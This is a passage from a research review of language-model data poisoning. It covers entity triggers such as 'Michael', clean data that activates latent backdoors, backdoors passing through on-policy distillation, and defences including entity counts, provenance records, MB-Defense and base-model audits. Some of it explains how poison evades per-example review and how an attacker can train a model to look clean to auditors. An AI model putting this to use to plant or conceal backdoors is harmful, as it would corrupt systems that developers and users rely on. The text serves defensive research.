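The two results are compatible. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the trigger appears in every poisoned example and in no clean ones, so clean text gives the model no evidence against the link between trigger and payload. In the plain version of Phantom Transfer, nothing in a request marks it as poisoned, so every clean answer works directly against the poison by showing the model how to reply to the same kind of request without the slant. Schrodi and colleagues had found something similar for subliminal learning, where taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher nearly removed the effect.

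In their fine-tuning experiment, Souly and colleagues also always included as many harmful requests without the trigger, answered by refusals, as poisoned requests with it. They varied the amount of other clean data, such as ordinary questions and answers. The result shows that unrelated data does not dilute a trigger, but it leaves open how many clean examples containing the trigger would. Yan and colleagues came close to testing this when they diluted their poisoned data with ordinary answers about Biden, which did weaken the slant.

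### Clean data that strengthens the poison

Adding clean examples can even make an attack work that would otherwise fail. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. Another copy of Qwen3-8B, trained on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 lists that an uninstructed Qwen3-8B had written for users with other names or no name, the trained model answered in German 72 per cent of the time if the prompt contained "Michael" and never if it contained another name or none.

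More training alone doesn't explain this. When the researchers trained the student on the poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture required, it gave no German answers. When they used twenty times as many poisoned lists, at most 4 per cent of its answers were in German. Removing the names from all the examples eliminated the effect in all nine settings they tried.

Clarke and colleagues explain the result with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the name Michael always occur together, so a student can't tell which of them goes with the German trait. The model assumes that the student finds it easier to attach the trait to the task, which is the more prominent feature. An ordinary chat question doesn't contain that task, so the trait doesn't show. Clean lists contain the task without the trait, which leaves the name as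 the better explanation. The share of the trait that a student shows on chat prompts with the name is

L = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)],

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0, for clean data unrelated to the poisoned task, to 1, for data that matches it. The constants a and c say how strongly training resists attaching the trait to the task and to the name, and c is much the larger.

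With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L ≈ 0.03, and adding 100,000 matching clean lists raises it to about 0.76. If the added data is unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 0.03 however much the developer adds. The formula also implies a minimum dose of poisoned data, since even unlimited clean data can't raise L above 1 / (1 + c/n_p).

The researchers chose the formula's constants, so its closeness to the observed 72 per cent means little. The experiment with a fixed total of 30,000 examples is a better test. The formula predicts the strongest effect when half the data is poisoned, but the effect peaked at 30 per cent, though the position of the peak varied between repetitions. The formula also can't explain why Gemma-3-4B learned the trait from 50,000 or more poisoned lists with no clean data.

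The experimental results match the formula on which kind of clean data matters. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean lists with general Alpaca instructions, the German answers disappeared. The effect also occurs without a teacher model. They trained Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which "Michael" asks for a bird and gets a name that went out of use long ago. The model then took on a nineteenth-century persona in about 8 per cent of its answers to Michael. When they added 20,000 examples in which other users got modern bird names, the figure rose to 72 per cent.

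"Michael" works here as an entity trigger. A developer who trains a trial model on a suspect dataset alone could find nothing wrong, then activate the backdoor by mixing the data with similar clean examples. This is consistent with the dilution that Yan and colleagues found, because their clean examples contained the trigger and weakened its link with the slant, while those of Clarke and colleagues left the trigger out. However, the new study tested only small language models. Its control prompts also used clearly different names, so nobody knows whether "Mike" or "Michelle" would have drawn German answers too.

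### Competing explanations

Cloud and colleagues attributed subliminal learning to the teacher and student models sharing a starting point, and other researchers have proposed that such models link certain tokens to an entity in the same way. A shared starting point can't fully explain Phantom Transfer, because training on Gemma-3's answers changed GPT-4.1, which has a different starting point.

Draganov and colleagues suggest instead that all these models learned similar associations because they were pretrained on much the same text. A teacher told to love Britain might choose slightly more British wording and examples, and any student pretrained on enough British writing would connect these with Britain. The few pro-UK answers that the informed filter flagged included one with British spelling and one that gave tea as an example of a liquid. The theory also fits the classifier's better-than-chance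 score and the attack's survival under rewriting, which changes the words more than the choice of example. Requests with many possible answers leave the teacher more room to show its preference, and they transferred it much better. Five thousand such requests brought Catholicism above 50 per cent, while the same number of moderately open ones left it below 20.

In one test, stronger hints in the text did not work better, although they should have if hints were all that mattered. Draganov and colleagues calculated the average difference between a model's internal activations with and without the instruction to favour an entity, then added it to the teacher's activations as it wrote, a technique called steering. The unfiltered answers were openly religious or admiring of Stalin, yet the students' success rates stayed below 20 per cent in most settings and never passed 26 per cent, even on the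 broader count. The researchers call the result confusing. Another group has explained subliminal learning as the student absorbing such a steering direction, and Draganov and colleagues accept that a different way of steering might succeed.

The training method may also explain the effect. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute than training all the weights. The evidence from Clarke and colleagues is mixed. Gemma-3-4B also learned to answer Michael in German when they trained all its weights, but in most of those runs it later stopped. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights, mattered more. When they used plain gradient descent instead of the usual adaptive rule, the LoRA-trained model never answered in German. Draganov and colleagues' experiments can't confirm or rule out this explanation,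 because they used LoRA for their open models and OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works.

### Backdoors that pass through distillation

In Phantom Transfer, the student is trained only on the teacher's text. Developers also train students on the teacher's probabilities, which carry much more information. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point in it, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

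Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked in *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* whether a teacher with a backdoor would pass it on this way. The triggers were real but uncommon words, such as "procure", placed naturally in a request, and the main payload was compliance with harmful requests. An attacker would publish the poisoned teacher and wait for a developer to use it. The attacker would have no control over the student's training, and the student's data would contain no bad answers, but the trigger must appear in some of the prompts that the student answers during training.

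When 0.5 per cent of the prompts contained the trigger, the four students produced the payload on between 31.7 and 71.7 per cent of triggered requests. At 2 per cent, the highest rate was 89.2 per cent, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama as both teacher and student. Three older forms of distillation, in which the student learns from answers the teacher wrote in advance, reached between 53 and 62 per cent on the same pair. The backdoor still spread when the researchers discarded every harmful answer the student wrote during training.

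The signal lies in how the trigger changes the teacher's probabilities. For each token v, Fu and colleagues define

δ(v) = log [q_T(v) / q_C(v)],

where q_T is the teacher's probability when the prompt contains the trigger and q_C its probability when a plain word stands there instead. Training on a triggered prompt pushes up the tokens with an above-average δ, so the student drifts towards the payload even while its own answers are still harmless. When the researchers averaged the two sets of teacher probabilities and so removed the difference, the gap between the student's behaviour with and without the trigger shrank almost to nothing.

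Their defence replaces uncommon words in the prompt with synonyms and compares the teacher's probabilities for the two versions. Wherever they differ too much, it trains on the probabilities from the reworded prompt. On the Llama pair, this reduced the success rate from 89 to 15 per cent.

In all four experiments, teacher and student came from the same model family, as in the subliminal learning that worked, so the study doesn't show whether the channel works between families. The trigger also has to appear in training, which an attacker can't count on for a given politician. The share of Alpaca requests that mention Biden is about a fortieth of the lowest share that Fu and colleagues tested. The defence would work poorly against an entity trigger because it skips common words, and a politician's name has no synonym that leaves the request unchanged. If the developer swapped in another politician,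 the teacher's probabilities should change even without a backdoor.

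## Why checking answers one by one misses the poison, and which checks catch it

Developers usually clean a training set by removing wrong answers. In a label check, an annotator reads one example at a time and decides whether its answer is right. This removes most dirty-label poison, but clean-label poison passes because the attacker submits only examples that an annotator would accept. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with the sentence "I like Joe Biden", which has to be labeled "positive". That label is correct however many such sentences the attacker adds, so a label check doesn't catch them.

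A model learns to speak badly of a politician when too many of the training answers about him are hostile. An annotator who judges each answer alone can't see that proportion, and has to give the same critical answer the same verdict whether the set is poisoned or clean. A rule that accepts honest criticism therefore also accepts the poison, while a rule that rejects all criticism removes the honest critical answers too and leaves a set that favours the politician.

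Relabelling the data doesn't help either, because annotators will choose the same labels again and the attacker's choice of texts doesn't change. With free-text answers, though, having a trusted model answer every request afresh should in principle remove a slant that is only in the answers, as in virtual prompt injection. Rewording the existing answers is less effective because it keeps their content, and it only weakened Phantom Transfer.

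Inspecting examples one at a time can still catch poison that is visible in a single answer, as ChatGPT's quality ratings did with most of the hostile answers about Biden. Rating quality is a stricter test than looking for errors, and the argument above applies only to poison that would also pass a quality rating. Loss is a partial exception because the model that computes it has already trained on the whole set, but the high-loss filter still missed half of the wrongly labelled Bond examples.

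### Fifty-two examples among 52,000

Reading a random sample of training examples can easily miss the poison. Suppose a developer has 52,000 examples, and an attacker wrote 52 of them, each a critical but defensible answer about the same politician. If the developer has someone read 520 examples chosen at random, each poisoned example has a 1 per cent chance of being in the sample. The chance that the sample contains at least one is about 1 − 0.99⁵², or 41 per cent.

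A reader who finds that one example sees an unfavourable opinion of a politician and has nothing to compare it with. The sample has only about a 10 per cent chance of containing two or more poisoned examples. For a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one, the developer would need to read about 2,900 examples. These would include three poisoned ones on average, and the reader would probably accept all three. Even someone who read the whole set would have no reason to reject any of the 52 if they judged each answer on its merits.

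### Counting by entity

The poison becomes visible when someone puts the answers about the politician side by side. Suppose that the set also contains 40 clean examples about him, 4 of them negative. With the poison, 56 of 92 are negative. At the clean rate of one in ten, the developer would expect about 9. If answers varied independently around that rate, the standard deviation of the count would be

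√(92 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 2.9,

so 56 is some 16 standard deviations too high.

The developer doesn't know the clean rate, however. They know that 56 of 92 answers are negative, but they have to estimate the expected rate from another source, such as an older dataset or answers about comparable politicians. If they assumed that 40 per cent of fair answers are negative, 56 would still be four standard deviations too high. At 50 per cent it would be only two, and a developer who ran the same test on 2,000 names would find about 40 at least two standard deviations above their expected rate by chance alone.

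The software also has to count all references to the same person together. The Biden phrases that Hughes and colleagues used in ToxScreen included "POTUS Joe" and "Commander-in-Chief Biden". If the 52 poisoned examples were spread evenly over five such phrases and the software treated each phrase as a separate entity, no count would rise by more than 11. A model then has to rate the sentiment towards the person in each answer, which takes little compute for 92 answers but adds up over thousands of names.

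A simpler check counts mentions and ignores sentiment. Alpaca's training set has seven requests that mention Biden, so adding 52 poisoned ones would make him about eight times as common. Nobody seems to have published this test on the poisoned Alpaca data. The closest thing is the word-frequency filter from Phantom Transfer, which divides a word's count in the suspect data by its count in a reference set and flags examples with unusually high ratios. Draganov and colleagues set the threshold so that the filter wrongly flagged 5 per cent of Dolly, another instruction dataset. A jump in mentions can have an innocent cause, such as a new batch of questions about current politics, so a developer would still have to read the answers together.

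Counting identifies a group of 92 examples but doesn't separate the 52 from the 40. The developer could delete all 92, leaving the model with whatever it learned about the politician in pretraining. Adding balanced answers instead would take 468 of them, none negative, to bring the negative share back to one in ten.

### One-sided coverage and missing names

Honest coverage of some names, such as a company known mainly for fraud, is nearly all negative. Suppose 36 of the 40 clean answers about such a company are negative. Adding 52 hostile ones makes 88 of 92, where a rate of 90 per cent predicts about 83. The gap is less than two standard deviations, so counting negative answers would not reveal the poison. The poison would also achieve little, because the model would criticise the company anyway. Flattering poison would stand out. Counting would not reveal a change from mild to savage criticism,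 since both count as negative.

Poisoned praise is harder to detect when the model already describes the person favorably. If the 40 honest examples were positive as often as clean Alpaca was about Biden (82.5 per cent), 33 of them would be positive, and adding 52 flattering examples would bring the total to 85 of 92. At the clean rate, the expected total is 76. The difference is about two and a half standard deviations, which is weak evidence when the developer is testing thousands of names.

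People disagree about how many answers should favour a contested subject such as abortion, so a developer who sets a baseline takes a side. Comparing similar people doesn't avoid the problem, since there was a gap between Trump and Biden even in clean Alpaca.

Counting by entity fails if the poison never names the entity, as in the Phantom Transfer data, where a count of Reagan's name would come to zero. Draganov and colleagues suggest that developers combine records of where data came from, audits of the data's overall distribution and audits of the finished model.

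They don't specify what an audit of the distribution should measure, but one candidate is the trace of the target that their classifier found in the answers. A signal too faint to sort single answers could still add up over thousands of them and show that the whole set is abnormal, just as a slightly loaded die shows its bias only after many throws. Nobody seems to have tried this on Phantom Transfer. A developer would need samples of the poison, or a clean dataset from the same teacher model, to know what to look for.

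### Provenance

A provenance record lists the source of each example, such as a contributor, website or dataset, and when it was supplied. With such records, a developer can group examples by source as well as by name. If one account had submitted all 52 poisoned examples in the invented dataset, it would have supplied more than half of the examples about the politician. That is suspicious whatever the tone of the answers, so the developer doesn't have to decide what fair coverage looks like. The developer can also delete that account's examples and keep the 40 honest ones, which a count by entity doesn't allow.

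An attacker with 52 accounts could hide this pattern by submitting one example from each. Records are also less useful for web text, because people copy it from site to site. Most of the state-scripted text that Waight and colleagues found had been copied this way. If the attacker supplied the whole dataset, as in the main Phantom Transfer experiments, a record would identify the publisher, but the developer would still have to decide whether to trust that publisher.

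Nobody seems to have measured how much poison such records would catch, so the case for them rests on this kind of reasoning. The records are hard to create afterwards, because a developer who merged many sources without recording which data came from each may be unable to separate them.

### Weakening triggers without finding them

In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) proposed MB-Defense, a method that defends a model without trying to find the poison. They presented it at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026.

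The developer begins by adding more poison. Four short, meaningless strings serve as triggers, each with a fixed run of random words as its answer, and examples of each replace 1 per cent of the training set. Kim and Lee argue that a model trained on this mixture comes to represent the attacker's trigger and the developer's triggers in a similar way. The developer then takes 128 examples known to be clean, inserts the strings into their requests, and trains the model to give the normal answers anyway. This second stage minimises

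L = CE(x, y) − λ log σ( π(y | x_d) / π(y_d | x_d) ),

averaged over the examples. CE is the ordinary training loss on a clean request x with answer y. The request x_d is the same one with a string inserted, and y_d is the run of random words. The function π gives the probability that the model assigns to an answer, σ squashes its input to a value between 0 and 1, and λ, which Kim and Lee set to 0.1, controls the weight of the second term. The loss falls as the normal answer becomes more probable relative to the random words. If the attacker's trigger shares a representation with the strings, it should lose its effect too.

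Kim and Lee tested MB-Defense with 20 per cent of Alpaca's data poisoned, many times the rate Yan and colleagues used to slant the model against Biden. The triggers were a rare string, an inserted sentence, a particular sentence structure and the style in which GPT-4o rewrites a request. Each attack aimed to make the model either give rude answers or refuse requests. On four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, attacks succeeded up to 96 per cent of the time without a defence and less than 4 per cent of the time in every case with MB-Defense. After the defence, Qwen3-8B answered 77 to 89 per cent of ordinary requests correctly, compared with 90 per cent for a model trained on clean data.

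None of the triggers Kim and Lee tested was a name or a topic. In an appendix, they test the fixed phrase "As my personal assistant," at the start of each request, which they call a semantic trigger. MB-Defense cut the attack's success rate with this phrase from 84 per cent to zero for rudeness and from 89 to 1 per cent for refusals. The phrase sounds natural, but it is still added to a request about another subject. Kim and Lee cite virtual prompt injection but don't test their defence against it, and they leave more sophisticated triggers to future work.

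The method may not transfer to names. To check that the triggers had merged, Kim and Lee measured how much the attacker's trigger and the developer's strings moved the model's internal state in the same directions. The overlap averaged 25 per cent for rudeness and 37 per cent for refusals, compared with 0.1 per cent or less for random directions. But in two of the eight attacks, a harmless inserted string or sentence overlapped with the attacker's trigger slightly more than the developer's strings did. The model may partly be learning to ignore anything odd in a request, which would not include a politician's name in a question about him. CROW probably failed against virtual prompt injection for a similar reason.

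The number of added strings also matters a great deal. On Qwen3-1.7B with the rudeness payload, four strings kept every attack's success rate at or below 0.5 per cent, but with six the rates ranged from 39 to 97 per cent. The rare-string attack worked 79 per cent of the time with six strings, up from 7 per cent with no defence. A developer who didn't know the attacker's trigger couldn't measure these rates, and so couldn't tell that the defence had made things worse.

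### Comparing the finished model with others

A tester can also leave the data alone and compare the suspect model with models known to be clean. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, worked out the method for image classifiers. They imagine a consumer protection authority that hires a company to train a model and wants to know whether the company planted anything in it. The authority chooses the data and the training recipe, so it can train 14 clean and 14 poisoned models of its own. It gives the company's model θ the score

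s(θ) = median of d(θ, θᵢ) over the clean models θᵢ,

where d measures how differently two models score the same images. A high score means that the model is unlike the clean ones, and the authority sets its threshold where it best separates its own 28 models.

The poisoned models were trained to put an unrelated kind of picture into an existing class, so a model might call fruit and vegetables "horse". Berta and colleagues add the share of poisoned models caught to the share of clean models cleared, then subtract 1, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On two standard image sets, the best version of the method scored 0.86 with ordinary training and 1 when the models had also been trained to resist small image distortions. K-Arm, a detector that searches for a small trigger pattern, never scored above 0.36.

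Their face-recognition experiment is the closest to an entity trigger. The models recognised 100 people, and the attacker added photographs of somebody else to one person's class. Results ranged from −0.43 to 0.71 depending on the comparison images, which a real authority would have to choose in advance.

Berta and colleagues estimate that their best version takes about a hundred times as much computation as training a single model, although the authority can reuse its threshold as long as the test task stays secret. The need for clean data is the larger obstacle. A developer who fears that an outsider has poisoned the training set can't use it to train a clean reference model, because the reference would be poisoned too. The method therefore suits cases in which the developer is the attacker, as in the study by Das and colleagues. Even then, a company that hadn't poisoned its model could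 fail the test because it cut training short to save money.

For a fine-tuned language model, the base model it started from can serve as the reference. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) used it in *Localize-and-Detect* to audit models in which a type of task triggers the payload, as in the *PoisonForge* benchmark, which they had helped to write. For each of 141 tasks, they gave both models the same text and measured how far their next-token predictions diverged. For the three tasks with the largest divergence, they sampled 90 answers per task from each model and looked for a word or phrase that appeared in at least 60 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the base model's.

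The study tested 108 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. In 53 of them, the planted content appeared in at least 60 per cent of the answers to the target task, and the audit named the right task for 45 of these. It also wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. Without the comparison with the base model, the search for repeated phrases flagged 28 of the 30 clean models on at least one task.

The audit finds only triggers that are on its list. When Sun and colleagues removed the target task from the list, the audit passed 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. In their tests on virtual prompt injection, the divergence step ranked the attacker's chosen type of request first among 14 candidates for six of seven poisoned models and for none of eight clean ones. A similar list of public figures might therefore point to a poisoned name. But the step that looks for repeated phrases would probably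 miss a slant, because hostile answers to different questions about Biden need not share any wording. The study doesn't report results from that step for virtual prompt injection.

Clean training on a subject also changes a model's predictions about it, so divergence alone isn't evidence of poison. Sun and colleagues compared their models' internal states with those of clean fine-tuned models, and the target task ranked in the top three for all 108. But in a smaller test with three tasks, the task ranked first on one of these internal measures in the clean models trained on it as well as in the poisoned ones.

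An attacker who controls the training can also train the model to resemble a clean one. Berta and colleagues tried this against their own method, which scored 0.72 on a mixed collection that included such models. Hughes and colleagues trained language models to match the original on inputs without the trigger. Planted sentiment still appeared in about 68 per cent of answers on average, excluding an 8-billion-parameter model that the training had damaged. The attacks on refusals mostly failed. An outsider who can only contribute examples does not control the training in this way.

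The table compares the checks, including the search for triggers in ToxScreen. "Untested" means that nobody seems to have published a measurement.

| Check | What it needs in advance | Cost | What it caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators check labels | Nothing | Reading time | Wrong labels, but not clean-label poison |
| Quality ratings by a model | A trusted rater | 82% of Alpaca's data | Most hostile answers about Biden and OpenAI, but less of the praise for Biden |
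| Removing high-loss examples | The right moment to measure the loss | 6.3% of the data and a second training run | Half of the wrongly labelled Bond examples |
| Counts by entity | Names, aliases and a fair baseline | A sentiment rating for each mention | Untested; can't work if the poison never names the entity |
| Provenance records | Records kept from the start | Record-keeping | Untested |
| Trigger search | The payload and, for a slant, its target | Millions of answers per model | Many inserted strings, but not the slant on Musk |
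| MB-Defense | 128 clean examples | Extra training and some accuracy | Inserted text, sentence structure and style; untested on topics and names |
| Clean reference models | Clean data and the full training recipe | About 100 training runs | Planted image classes; untested on language models |
| Comparison with the base model | The base model and a list that includes the trigger | Answers from both models on each shortlisted task | 45 of 53 strong task-triggered attacks on Llama; untested on a slant about a person |
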